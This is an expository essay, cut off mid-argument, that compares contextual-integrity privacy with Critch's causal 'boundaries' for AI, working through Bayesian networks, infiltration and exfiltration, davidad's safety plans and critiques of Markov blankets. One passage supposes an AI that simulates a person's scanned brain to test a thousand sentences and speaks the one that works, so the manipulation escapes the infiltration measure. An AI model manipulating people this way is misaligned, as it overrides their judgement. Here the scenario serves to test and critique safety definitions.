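# Informational boundaries for AI: contextual norms versus fixed causal membranes

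## The question and the ideas it uses

An informational boundary is a limit on which information may pass between parties, or on how outside information may affect someone. People keep such boundaries every day, usually without stating them. For example, a patient describes symptoms to a doctor but not to a neighbour. An AI system that handles somebody's correspondence has to keep them too, so its designers need an account of what a boundary is and when one has been violated. The philosophy of privacy offers an account based on contextual norms, and AI safety offers one based on fixed causal membranes.

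We can use one example to compare contextual norms with fixed causal membranes. Ana has had seizures, and a specialist at another hospital has diagnosed her with epilepsy. At her next appointment she tells her own doctor, who types a note and emails her a copy. Ana's AI assistant can read her email and calendar and write messages for her. Her calendar shows two visits to a neurology clinic. Her manager writes to ask why she will be away on Thursday, and her sister writes to ask how the appointment went.

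The assistant must decide what to pass on to either of them. It must also decide what it may infer, since the clinic visits would suggest a diagnosis even if the doctor had never sent the note. Finally, it must decide how it may influence Ana herself, since it could remind her about her tablets, frighten her with statistics or steer her towards one treatment.

Ana is the data subject, the person the information is about. If the assistant mentioned epilepsy to the manager, that would be onward disclosure, which means passing on information about someone after that person has shared it. A crossing is any passage through a boundary, whereas a violation is a crossing or a flow that is wrong. When Ana tells her doctor, that is a crossing, but nobody would call it a violation.

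### Two answers

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, as presented in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), defines privacy as the flow of personal information in line with the legitimate norms of its social context. A practice violates privacy when the flows it generates breach those norms. A context is a social sphere such as healthcare or education, with its own roles, activities, purposes and values. Ana and her doctor are still within healthcare when they talk by telephone, because a context is not a place. The norms determine who may send what information, about whom, to whom and on what terms. Nissenbaum does not presume that information should be withheld, and the doctor may well be right to send the note to the specialist. But she gives prospective employers as an example of people with whom healthcare professionals should not share patient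 information. An assistant that followed this account would have to recognise that the note belongs to healthcare and that the manager is asking from within the workplace. It would then presumably confirm that Ana has an appointment without saying what it is for.

The other account defines the boundary by cause and effect. Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, starts from living systems and gives a cell membrane, the fence around a yard and a national border as examples. Each is a causal boundary, or membrane, which is a part of the world that approximately separates the inside of a system from its environment, so that influence passes through it. Ana's inside is roughly her body and mind; her senses are the channel inward, and her speech and actions are the channel outward. Critch measures the influence that bypasses these channels, calling it infiltration on the way in and exfiltration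 on the way out. The diagnosis reached the doctor because Ana chose to speak, so it went through the outward channel and was not exfiltration. An assistant that followed this account would check, without needing to know what healthcare is, whether the effect of each possible action on Ana goes through what she perceives and whether what comes out of her goes through what she does.

The choice between the contextual and causal accounts would matter little for a human secretary, who works in one office and learns its customs within weeks. An AI assistant works for many people at once, and for Ana alone it may handle a doctor's note, a payslip and a quarrel with her sister in one morning. Under the contextual account, its designers must give it many sets of norms and a way to tell which set applies. The causal account lets them use the same test in every setting, but the assistant then needs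 a reasonably accurate picture of what influences what, including how its own words influence Ana. Under either account, a mistake will recur wherever the same system runs.

### Causal graphs and conditional independence

The causal account uses a little mathematics, all of which Ana's case can illustrate. Its basic tool is the Bayesian network. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 2011) describes this as a graph whose nodes represent variables and whose arrows represent dependencies between them, with no loops allowed. In Pearl's example, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs, both of these affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. No arrow runs from season to slipperiness, because the season affects slipperiness only through the conditions in between.

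A node's parents are the nodes whose arrows point into it. Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, call the network causal when the parents of each node are its direct causes. Ana's case gives a causal graph with three nodes. Let *D* be whether the specialist diagnosed epilepsy, *W* whether Ana's words to her doctor report epilepsy, and *N* whether the doctor's note records it:

*D* → *W* → *N*

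The doctor has not seen the specialist's report and knows only what Ana says, hence the missing arrow from *D* to *N*. The probability of any combination of the three is then a product, with one factor for each node given its parents:

P(*d*, *w*, *n*) = P(*d*) × P(*w* | *d*) × P(*n* | *w*)

The direction of the arrows matters when somebody intervenes. If the assistant reads a note that records epilepsy, it should think the diagnosis more likely, but a clerk who enters epilepsy in the note by mistake doesn't change the diagnosis. Pearl and Russell represent such an intervention by deleting the arrows into the node that somebody has set, here the arrow from *W* to *N*, and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. They point out that an arrow from smoke to fire could reproduce the same probabilities as an arrow from fire to smoke, but only the second makes a causal network. An assistant could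 draw inferences about Ana from the probabilities alone, but it needs to know the causes to predict how its own messages will affect her.

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of the two doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose that half of all patients with Ana's symptoms have epilepsy, that Ana reports the specialist's finding correctly nine times in ten, and that the doctor writes down her report correctly nine times in ten. When the diagnosis is epilepsy, the note records epilepsy with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, since two errors cancel out. When the diagnosis is something else, the probability is 0.18, so the note and the diagnosis are dependent. But on visits when Ana says she has epilepsy, the note records it with probability 0.9, whatever the specialist found. Given *W*, *D* and *N* are independent,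 and a person who heard Ana speak learns nothing more about the diagnosis from the note.

### Mutual information

Independence is a yes-or-no matter. Mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, gives the amount of dependence:

I(*X*; *Y*) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. The fraction inside the logarithm is a pair's actual probability divided by the probability it would have if the two variables were independent. The result is in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

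A yes/no fact carries 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. If Ana never made a mistake, her words would copy the diagnosis, and only two combinations could occur, each with probability ½. If her words and the diagnosis were independent, each of these combinations would have probability ¼. The ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the average is 1 bit. If she makes one error in ten, her words carry about 0.53 bits about the diagnosis, and after the doctor's errors the note carries about 0.32. If only one patient in a hundred had epilepsy, even a perfect report would carry about 0.08 bits on average, because the answer would nearly always be the expected one.

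Conditional mutual information, I(*X*; *Y* | *Z*), is mutual information calculated with *Z* held fixed, then averaged over the values of *Z*. In the chain, I(*D*; *N* | *W*) is zero because *D* and *N* are independent given *W*, as found above. Critch uses conditional mutual information to define the measures of infiltration and exfiltration.

The calendar shows why it is useful to measure the amount of information. The diagnosis leads to clinic visits as well as to Ana's words, so a fuller graph has a second arrow from *D*, leading to a node *C* for the calendar entries. The entries depend on the diagnosis even when Ana's words are known, so I(*D*; *C* | *W*) is above zero. An assistant that reads only the calendar can gain some fraction of a bit about the diagnosis without being told anything.

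### Pearl's Markov blanket

Pearl coined the term "Markov blanket" in 1988. A Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables whose values, once known, make that variable statistically independent of everything outside the set. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, describe it as a formal property of nodes in a Bayesian network. The arrows in such a network show which nodes make up a node's blanket, namely its parents, its children (the nodes its arrows point to) and the children's other parents.

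In the chain without the calendar, the diagnosis has no parents and one child, Ana's words, which have no other parent. Its blanket is therefore {*W*}. The doctor's note has one parent and no children, so its blanket is also {*W*}. Ana's words have the diagnosis as parent and the note as child, so their blanket is {*D*, *N*}, and no variable is left outside it. If the chain is extended with an arrow from the note to a reply *R* that the assistant sends to the manager, the blanket of Ana's words is still {*D*, *N*}, but *R* now lies outside it. To someone who knows both the diagnosis and the note, the reply gives no further evidence of what Ana said.

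The blanket includes the children's other parents because of a pattern that Pearl and Russell call "explaining away". Rain and a running sprinkler can both wet a pavement, and the two are independent until an observer sees that the pavement is wet. The wet pavement makes both more likely, but if the observer then sees that the sprinkler is on, they have less reason to believe in rain.

In Ana's case, suppose that her sister comes to half of her appointments and that Ana is reluctant to mention epilepsy in front of her. Now *W* has two parents, the diagnosis and the sister's presence. Suppose also, with slightly different probabilities from before, that Ana never claims a diagnosis she lacks, and that she mentions a real one 90% of the time when alone with the doctor and 30% of the time when her sister is there. If she says nothing about epilepsy on some visit, the probability that she has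 it falls from 50% to about 29%. If the doctor then recalls that the sister was in the room, which partly explains the silence, the probability rises to about 41%. Knowing Ana's words is no longer enough to make the diagnosis independent of everything else, so its blanket now also includes her sister's presence.

Pearl defines the Markov blanket of a variable in a graph that someone has drawn. Critch applies the idea to a whole living system as it changes over time, and summarises a boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

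### Where the two accounts began

The contextual account grew out of the question of how privacy applies to information that nobody had hidden. In April 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM database of names, addresses, estimated incomes and buying habits for about 120 million people in the United States. The companies received some 30,000 letters of protest and cancelled the product in January 1991, while insisting that it would not have violated anyone's privacy. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, treated this as an example of what she called the problem of privacy in public. Philosophers and lawyers had mostly defended intimate information and the private sphere, so their arguments gave little support to people who objected to the collection and sale of ordinary records.

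Nissenbaum proposed that people judge information by whether it fits the situation. They readily give doctors the details of their physical condition, but may resent it when a supermarket sells a record of their purchases to a list service for magazine subscriptions. She wrote that people maintain contextual integrity when they respect the norms of a situation, though she admitted at the time that she had no ready theory of contexts and their norms. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's "spheres of justice" to make the idea a benchmark for privacy. She distinguished norms of appropriateness, which govern what information fits a context, from norms of distribution, which govern how it may be passed on. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrated appropriateness with a medical example close to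 Ana's, in which it is appropriate to discuss a patient's physical condition but not the patient's salary.

The idea of boundaries came into AI safety through game theory. Theorists who model a negotiation usually need to know what each side falls back on if the talks fail. In 2022 Critch proposed that existing boundaries, such as the walls of a home a person can safely return to, help determine this fallback. The plan of the *«Boundaries» Sequence* runs from this problem in game theory to AI alignment and the risk of human extinction. Critch gave a formal definition in October 2022. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others had already used Markov blankets to describe living systems, and Critch noted the similarity but preferred to build on Pearl's causal diagrams. He hoped to apply the result to eight problems in AI safety, including how to confine an AI system and how to make one that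 accepts correction.

The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) records that others took up the idea quickly. In December 2022 the researcher known as davidad included boundaries in the Open Agency Architecture, a plan for getting useful work out of very capable AI under safety conditions that people can check. A month later davidad named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as a favourite goal for such a system, less ambitious than human values as a whole. A workshop followed. The compiler prefers "membranes" because "boundaries" also has an everyday sense. Critch had already warned readers that he did not just mean "an arbitrary constraint or social norm".

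## Boundaries as causal separation

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines a living system as a part of the world that has a causal boundary and makes decisions that maintain that boundary. Critch's definition contains no norms, purposes or preferences. Ana and a bacterium are both living systems by this definition. Critch also means it to cover humanity as a whole, because he wants AI to respect humanity's efforts to continue existing.

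### The world in four parts

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the future depends on the past only through the present. Each state *W* includes every detail of the world at that moment. Someone who knew the whole state at noon could not forecast one o'clock any better by learning what happened at eleven. Ana's diagnosis last month still affects her today, but only through the traces it left in her memory and the specialist's files, which are part of today's state.

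He then splits each state into four parts:

- The environment, *E*, is everything outside the system. For Ana it includes her doctor, her manager and her AI assistant.
- The interior, *V*, is what the boundary encloses. Critch calls it the "viscera", and for Ana it includes her thoughts as well as her organs.
- The active boundary, *A*, consists of the boundary features that the interior mainly controls, such as Ana's speech and movements.
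- The passive boundary, *P*, consists of the boundary features that the environment mainly controls, such as the sound reaching her ears.

Every detail belongs to exactly one of the four parts. The parts need not be separate regions of space. The direction of Ana's gaze is mostly her own doing and belongs to *A*, while the light falling on her retina belongs to *P*, although both concern the same eye. "Active" also doesn't mean voluntary. A blush belongs to *A* because Ana's interior controls it, even if she wanted to prevent it.

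Scott Garrabrant, whose earlier formalism of "Cartesian frames" resembles Critch's, objected in the comments that both sides, or neither, may seem to control some features of a boundary, such as the pressure on Ana's palm during a handshake. Critch replied that one could calculate each side's share of control with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, and assign the feature to whichever side has more. Garrabrant found this "a little too approximate".

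Each of the four parts could in principle affect each of the four at the next time step, which gives sixteen possible arrows. A prime marks the next step. Critch requires four of the arrows to be nearly absent:

| Influence of | on *V′* | on *A′* | on *P′* | on *E′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V* | allowed | allowed | nearly absent | nearly absent |
| *A* | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| *P* | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
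| *E* | nearly absent | nearly absent | allowed | allowed |

The environment can therefore affect Ana's interior only through the boundary, which takes at least two steps. Light in the room strikes her eyes, and her eyes then affect her brain. In the other direction, a thought becomes a sentence, which then reaches the room.

Critch writes "nearly" because no real boundary is perfect. Chris Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), which restates Critch's definition without most of the mathematics, gives two examples of leakage. Airborne viruses affect people in ways they cannot control, and brain waves spread into the surroundings. Lakin adds that living things work to reduce leakage. For example, a bacterium takes in what it needs through gates and channels in its membrane, and people often change their behaviour when they suspect that somebody can predict them.

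### Infiltration and exfiltration

To say how far a real system falls short of the ideal, Critch measures what passes along the four forbidden arrows. He uses conditional mutual information:

Infiltration = Agg I((*V′*, *A′*); *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*)

Exfiltration = Agg I((*P′*, *E′*); *V* | *A*, *P*, *E*)

"Agg" stands for some way of combining the values from all time steps into one number, such as their average or their maximum.

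Infiltration measures how much learning the state of the environment helps an observer predict Ana's next thoughts and actions, when the observer already knows everything about her at this moment, including what she is seeing and hearing. It is the average improvement in the prediction, in bits. If the environment can affect Ana only through her senses, infiltration is zero, because the observer already knows what her senses are receiving. Exfiltration measures how much learning Ana's interior state helps an observer who already knows the environment and her whole boundary predict what the environment and her senses will be like next. Critch uses the term "perfect information boundary" when both measures are zero.

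Critch calls his boundary a *directed* Markov blanket because it has separate channels for outward influence (*A*) and inward influence (*P*). An ordinary Markov blanket is symmetric. If Ana's interior is independent of the environment given her boundary, the environment is also independent of her interior, so this condition can't distinguish a machine that reads her mind from one that controls it. Critch's measures can, because each tracks how one side now affects the other a moment later. Garrabrant wrote that he had been thinking of boundaries as symmetric, and that the post showed him how much this mistake mattered.

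Critch leaves open how to aggregate exfiltration over time, but the choice affects the result. Suppose a machine reads half a bit from Ana's brain once in a thousand time steps and her boundary is otherwise perfect. The maximum exfiltration is half a bit, while the average is 0.0005 bits. An average seems a poor choice for privacy, since a single reading may give someone all the information they want from her.

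Critch acknowledges that his model, with its single sequence of moments, leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but he doubts that this makes the concept useless. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written dialogue with Lakin, davidad calls the single sequence "clearly inadequate" and prefers an ordering that records only which events can influence which. According to davidad, Garrabrant would like to remove time from the definition altogether.

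### A brain scan and a spoken sentence

A small calculation shows what exfiltration measures. Suppose Ana has privately decided whether to keep taking her tablets. Nothing in her behaviour or surroundings hints at her decision, and to everyone else yes and no are equally likely. A scanner then reads the decision directly from her brain and is wrong one time in ten.

The scanner's display is part of *E′*. To an observer who knows only the environment and Ana's boundary, the display is equally likely to show either answer, so the uncertainty about it is 1 bit. To an observer who also knows Ana's decision, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the scanner has made an error:

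−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

Mutual information is the amount by which the uncertainty falls. Exfiltration at this step is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

Now suppose there is no scanner and Ana tells her doctor what she has decided. At the first step, her decision passes from *V* to *A′* as she puts it into words. Exfiltration is zero because it covers only what reaches *P′* and *E′*. At the next step, her words reach the doctor. Exfiltration is again zero because the formula holds Ana's current actions fixed, and once her words are known, her decision doesn't help further in predicting what the doctor hears.

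The doctor may well learn more from the sentence than anyone could from the scan. If Ana misreported her decision one time in ten, the doctor would learn exactly as much as from the scan, 0.531 bits, and exfiltration would still be zero. The measure therefore depends on the route information takes out of her. Exfiltration would also be zero if she told the doctor under threat, or if her manager guessed the decision from a blush.

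The order of events also matters. If Ana has already told the doctor her decision accurately, the environment contains it before the scanner starts. The scan then adds no information, so exfiltration is zero even though a machine has read her brain. If she misreports one time in ten, and her errors are independent of the scanner's, the scan adds about 0.21 bits. *E* includes everyone except Ana, so a fact her doctor knows already counts as outside her, even if the scanner's display is on her manager's desk.

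### The decision rule

Critch's definition also requires that a living system make decisions, which he treats as things an observer can predict from the system itself. A decision rule takes the present values of *V*, *A* and *P*, but not the environment *E*, and gives probabilities for the next values of *V* and *A*. The true probabilities may depend on *E* too, and Critch calls the gap between them and the rule's probabilities the description error. He allows different measures of this error, provided that each is zero exactly when the rule gives the true probabilities.

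A rule can therefore describe Ana perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Suppose a rule gives the true probabilities in every situation. Since *E* is not one of its inputs, the rule gives the same probabilities for any state of the environment when *V*, *A* and *P* are fixed. The true probabilities must then also be the same, so learning *E* cannot improve the prediction, which is the definition of zero infiltration.

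Suppose a device in the waiting room can send pulses into Ana's brain that she can't feel, and it is on half the time. She reaches for her tablets with probability 0.9 when it is on and 0.1 when it is off. A rule that omits the device can do no better than predict 0.5. Infiltration, calculated as for the scanner, is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

One error measure Critch suggests is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprise, in bits, from predicting with the decision rule instead of the true probabilities. For the waiting-room device it is also 0.531 bits, because on this measure the smallest error any decision rule can achieve at a given step equals the infiltration at that step. Infiltration is therefore the part of Ana's behaviour that even the best account of her own decisions could not predict.

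If the assistant instead spoke a reminder that changed her behaviour just as much, infiltration would be zero, because the sound would be part of *P* and a decision rule could include her response to it. The formula does not address whether every influence through hearing is harmless, which is a question about persuasion.

A low description error does not mean that Ana decides well. Her rule might be to skip the tablets whenever it rains, and an observer who knew this could predict her very accurately. Critch differs from Friston on this point. In a 2022 book, Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston use nearly the same four-part division, but they assume that a living system minimises free energy, a quantity related to surprise. Critch thinks that many organisms settle for what is good enough, and that the ones that last are those that keep themselves working as decision-makers.

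The definition is therefore partly circular, as Critch intends. A rule can describe Ana well over a whole month only if infiltration stays low throughout and her choices do not end the process it describes. If she stops taking her tablets and has a severe seizure, the rule that predicted her at breakfast may fail by lunchtime. Critch gives the environment a matching "situation rule", which predicts the next *P* and *E* without using *V* and fits perfectly only when exfiltration is zero. An environment that keeps this rule valid is hospitable to the system, and Critch suggests this as a definition of having a niche.

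All these quantities refer to the complete state of the world, so nobody could calculate them for a real person. Critch says an organism, or someone observing it, would use compressed versions of the four variables, and he leaves those for later work. Even the scanner example treats Ana's mind as one yes/no fact.

### From separation to safety

AI researchers commonly plan to have an AI learn what people want and then help them get it. Critch hopes that boundaries can serve some of the purposes that preferences usually serve in this research. In a passage that Lakin quotes in a later post, *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Critch says that he aims to treat boundaries "as more fundamental than preferences", and that they probably give a better basis for relations between humanity and AI. In Lakin's example, leaving a bacterium's membrane intact is enough to respect it,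 so nobody needs to work out what the bacterium wants.

The argument for this rests on agreement between observers. Critch defines boundaries in terms of mutual information and causation, which mean the same thing to everyone, whereas preferences are often specific to whoever holds them. He expects standard ways of respecting boundaries to emerge when many living systems share a world, because different parties can more easily agree on a rule stated in widely understood terms. He calls this speculation, though he suspects there is a theorem behind it. He also points to the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects. He regards science as a kind of superhuman intelligence, and respect for a subject's autonomy is among the firmest rules it has adopted for treating individual people.

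The claim to objectivity is only partly convincing. Two observers with the same complete data would calculate the same infiltration, but the data include *V*, Ana's interior, where the preferences Critch hoped to avoid are also hidden. To find out how much the scanner reveals about her decision, somebody must compare its display with the decision itself, and the usual way to learn the decision is to ask her.

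Lakin used the mathematics to define wrongdoing: "Boundary violations are infiltration across human Markov blankets." The hypothesis is that most active harm from AI, perhaps all of it, forcibly breaks the causal separation between people and their environment. Murder would break a physical boundary, and taking control of somebody's mind would break an informational one. If that is right, and if an AI can locate the boundaries at all, developers could task it with leaving them intact.

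Lakin's sentence is a stronger statement than Critch's own. Critch gives the example of two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA, so that material crosses both boundaries. He says that Alex has not violated Bailey's boundary, as long as Bailey's decision rule kept operating and Bailey decided to open up. For Critch, a crossing is a violation when it overrides the other party's decision rule. Lakin's sentence, taken literally, has no exception for crossings that leave the decision rule intact. It would treat an injection of a drug that Ana had asked for as a violation, if the drug acted on her body without passing through her senses.

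Lakin presents membranes as a bare minimum standard of safety. If Ana's membrane stays intact, she remains safe and in charge of what is inside it, but nothing good has to happen to her. Some of Lakin's readers doubted that membranes secure even this minimum. One imagined an attacker, Bob, who knows that Steve cares about certain kinds of minds. Bob creates such minds and makes them suffer, without telling Steve. No influence reaches Steve, so infiltration is zero, but Bob has done what Steve would most have wanted to prevent. The reader added that people might patch every such gap they could think of, and a cleverer AI would still find others.

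Another reader suspected that any definition would fail in one of two ways. If the membrane were small, there would be easy ways to torture or destroy the person without piercing it. If it covered everything the person cares about, different people's membranes would constantly overlap, and the definition would depend mainly on some notion of implied consent. Neither reader proved that a workable definition is impossible. The example of Steve does show that low infiltration is not enough for safety, but Lakin had called it only "a good chunk" of what safety should mean.

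davidad's ambitions were more specific. In the dialogue with Lakin, he says he ultimately wants to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, "at the most ambitious", against excluding humans from cooperation. He took these three categories from the moral philosopher Garrett Cullity's book *Concern, Respect, & Cooperation*. The injunctions had to be formal so that people could check an AI's plans against them in the Open Agency Architecture. He credits the mathematics of boundaries to Critch.

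Infiltration fits the injunctions against harm and disrespect for autonomy fairly directly. A poison and the waiting-room device both change Ana's interior without going through her senses. The link to cooperation is less obvious. An AI that models people's minds well enough might treat people as predictable machinery, like the background characters in a video game. Davidad suggests that the AI could instead use boundaries to find the humans in its model of the world, and then treat each as a player whose choices count. He says he has not thought much about this. He also agrees with Lakin that boundaries alone will not keep people safe, and that an AI would need further goals such as clean air and water.

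### Privacy and free will

Davidad does not name privacy among his three injunctions, and Lakin's definition of a violation covers only inward influence. Garrabrant had given inward and outward influence equal weight. A physical boundary makes its two sides independent of each other by keeping some objects inside and others out. Garrabrant proposed ignoring the objects and keeping only the independence. Keeping information in then maintains the privacy of the inside, and stopping outside features from controlling the inside maintains its free will. Critch's terms for these two conditions are low exfiltration and low infiltration.

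On this pairing, the scanner invades Ana's privacy and the waiting-room device interferes with her free will. Lakin referred readers to the pairing in a footnote. The main text of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* explains exfiltration and observes that people do not want others to read their minds. But its definition of a violation omits exfiltration, which the footnote glosses as "privacy and the absence of mind-reading". The later post on safety treats low infiltration as a sign that nothing has pierced a membrane. It mentions exfiltration in a parenthesis that ends with a question mark, and the attached footnote includes the sentence "I need to think more about this."

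This order of priorities is understandable in work that began with the fear that AI might kill or control people. An AI could read Ana's mind and leave her unharmed, whereas the waiting-room device changes her at once. But the two halves are hard to separate in practice. In the dialogue with davidad, Lakin remarks that other agents are sovereign from someone's point of view only while that person lacks information about their internal state. An AI that had a detailed scan of Ana's brain and could simulate it could try a thousand sentences on the copy, then say to Ana whichever one worked. The sentence would reach her through her ears, so infiltration would be zero. The only forbidden influence would be the exfiltration at the start, which is not a violation under Lakin's definition.

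Lakin's definition would give an assistant little guidance when Ana's manager asks about Thursday. The assistant's reply could affect Ana only through her senses, so it would not count as a violation. Adding exfiltration to the definition would give the assistant a reason not to use brain scanners, but it would not help with the manager's question, because Ana told her doctor herself and the diagnosis has been in the environment ever since.

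### The work in 2026

The plan to build boundaries into a large safety system depended heavily on davidad, who has since moved on. By early 2024 he had about £50 million of British government money to pursue the Open Agency Architecture through Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In November 2025 he cancelled a planned round of funding for machine-learning research, explaining in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general-purpose models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. He handed the programme over to Nora Ammann after almost three years in charge, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million and lists him as a technical adviser.

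The programme's founders originally wanted to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme will now concentrate on tools that AI agents can use to produce mathematically verified software, beginning with cybersecurity, and will run until the end of 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists some theoretical work as active, including an Oxford project on formally certifying AI agents, but several other theory projects have closed.

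Ammann keeps some of the old ambition in her account of specifications, the formal statements of what a system may and may not do. Her example is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. The applications she suggests include cryptographic libraries, power grids and medical device controllers, but none of them specifies a person's boundary. To decide which risks are acceptable, she proposes consulting the people affected and aggregating their preferences, whereas Critch had hoped to start from something more basic than preferences.

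In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, davidad says that the Open Agency Architecture assumed the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely, and that he no longer thinks this is possible. He now puts his hopes in AI systems that are themselves wise and good, and sees formal proofs as a way for them to establish trust with each other. Formal injunctions would matter less to such an AI, because it would rely on its own judgement about how to treat Ana.

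People who study the theory of agents still use Critch's definition. Posts that link to *«Boundaries», Part 3a* include one from December 2025 on discovering agents without supervision and one from March 2026 on defining the goals of agents that are part of the world they act in.

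## Whether causal structure fixes a single boundary

Critch's formula for infiltration measures how much leaks through a boundary, but only after somebody has divided the world into an interior, a boundary and an environment. It doesn't determine whether there is a single right way to divide it. Much of the appeal of the causal account depends on there being a single right division, because an AI could then find people's boundaries without asking about anyone's norms or interests.

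Suppose Ana's doctors treat her epilepsy with an implanted stimulator that sends pulses to a nerve in her neck. If the stimulator belongs to the environment, its pulses reach her interior without passing through her senses, so they count as infiltration. If it belongs to her interior, the formula holds its state fixed along with the rest of her, and the infiltration disappears. Most people would say the stimulator is part of her, but an analyst could also count the hidden device in the waiting room as part of her interior. The infiltration from that device's pulses would then fall from 0.531 bits to zero, provided that nothing else outside her controlled the device.

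Critch also requires a living system to make decisions that maintain its boundary, and the implant helps Ana keep making decisions. But the waiting-room device does too, since it makes her more likely to take her tablets, so something else has to explain why the implant belongs to her and the device doesn't.

### Maps and physical edges

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature following Karl Friston confuses two things. They use the name "Pearl blanket" for the formal property of a Bayesian network, which is a tool for analysing a model, and "Friston blanket" for a supposed physical edge between an agent and its environment. Step by step, their argument runs roughly as follows:

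1. A Markov blanket exists only relative to a model, that is, to a set of variables and the independencies among them.
2. Which model a scientist uses depends partly on the available data and on how much detail the question needs.
3. Where the blanket lies therefore depends partly on the scientist's choices.
4. Where an organism physically ends does not depend on a scientist's choices.
5. Finding a blanket in a model is therefore not enough to show where the organism ends.

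Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles moved through a fluid under short-range forces, some Newtonian and some electrochemical, until they formed a blob. Friston recorded which particles affected which electrochemically, took the eight most densely coupled as the interior, and traced their parents, children and co-parents to find the blanket. The blanket surrounded the eight particles much as a membrane surrounds a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that this is to be expected, because the forces act only at short range. They also object that Friston had to pick the interior before he could find the blanket, and that he gave no reason for leaving the Newtonian forces out of the record.

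A second example concerns the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer can make the neurons in a patient's spine fire, and so can a command from the patient's brain. If the modeller treats the brain's command as the interior, the hammer falls within its blanket because it is a co-parent, as the sister's presence was in the example of Ana's diagnosis. The doctor's hammer then counts as part of the patient's boundary. The physician Rainer Spiegel (2022), in *Good theoretical debate, but insufficient proof of concept*, replied that the true reflex does not involve the brain, and that this odd result disappears if the graph leaves out the brain's command. He added that it would return if the modeller included other medically relevant causes.

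Several of the 35 commentaries on the article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* accept that scientists choose their models but deny that this makes the boundaries unreal. In *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, Sánchez-Cañizares (2022) compares blankets with ordinary practice in physics. A physicist must separate a system from its surroundings before calculating anything, and learns only from the results whether the separation was a good one. Sánchez-Cañizares argues that if a boundary condition holds over a relevant period, the blanket is a real boundary for that period, even if it later shifts. In *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, Kiefer and Hohwy (2022) add that the choice of model shows only that the world contains many sets of dependencies, each of which may be real.

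The reply seems right that boundaries can be real even if we choose which ones to describe. A cartographer's choice to map rivers and not roads doesn't affect whether the rivers exist. But the reply gives up the idea that there is only one boundary.

In *What realism about agents requires*, the philosopher Mark Sprevak (2022) willingly gives up the idea of a single boundary. On his view, cells, brain regions, individual people and nations can all count as agents, and some of these agents are nested or overlap. Sprevak holds that people should say what sort of agent they mean before asking where its boundary lies. The extra assumptions that Bruineberg and colleagues distrust are then needed to specify the sort of agent, and a scientist can make them without treating agents as a convenient fiction.

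Andy Clark, a philosopher who has long argued that the tools people think with can be part of their minds, reached a similar view earlier. In a passage that Bruineberg and colleagues quote, he takes a blanket as evidence of some kind of real boundary but says such boundaries are "often both malleable (over time) and multiple (at a given time)". This is awkward for AI safety because Ana's assistant might be inside her boundary while it manages her calendar, and its influence on her would then not count as infiltration, which covers only influence from outside.

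Van Es and Hipolito go further and tie boundaries to the researcher's interests. A scientist can study a small system to explain how a baseball player catches a ball, but must include the other players and the score to explain the play that the catch is part of. Van Es and Hipolito accept this because they think science needs only the boundaries its questions require. An engineer who wants an AI to respect boundaries has more reason to worry, because the AI might have interests of its own.

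In *The Emperor Is Naked*, their response to the commentaries, Bruineberg and colleagues say they never meant to reject scientific realism in general. They still ask for a stable and non-arbitrary way to match the model to its target, and note that Friston's formalism has so far worked only on toy models that assume this match. If researchers must select the interesting boundary in advance, the Markov blanket cannot be what identifies it.

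One technical objection to Friston's definition does not apply to Critch's formula. The version of Friston's definition based on a system's long-run statistics requires the interior to be independent of the environment once the blanket's present state is known. According to the response, Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl showed that such a system cannot remember anything beyond what it is currently sensing. Ana remembers her diagnosis with her eyes shut, and her memory matches the specialist's file, so she would have no blanket of this kind. Critch's formula avoids this problem because it holds her whole present state fixed, including her memory.

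He also avoids choosing a graph, because his world-state includes every detail. But somebody still has to divide those details into four parts, and any calculation requires deciding which details to leave out. The argument about models therefore applies to every version of his definition that an AI could use.

### An agent that moves

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski published an argument, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat, that blankets cannot enclose even one clearly chosen agent. It assumes a physical model of the world, with variables for what is in each place at each time:

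1. A Markov blanket in such a model is a fixed set of these variables.
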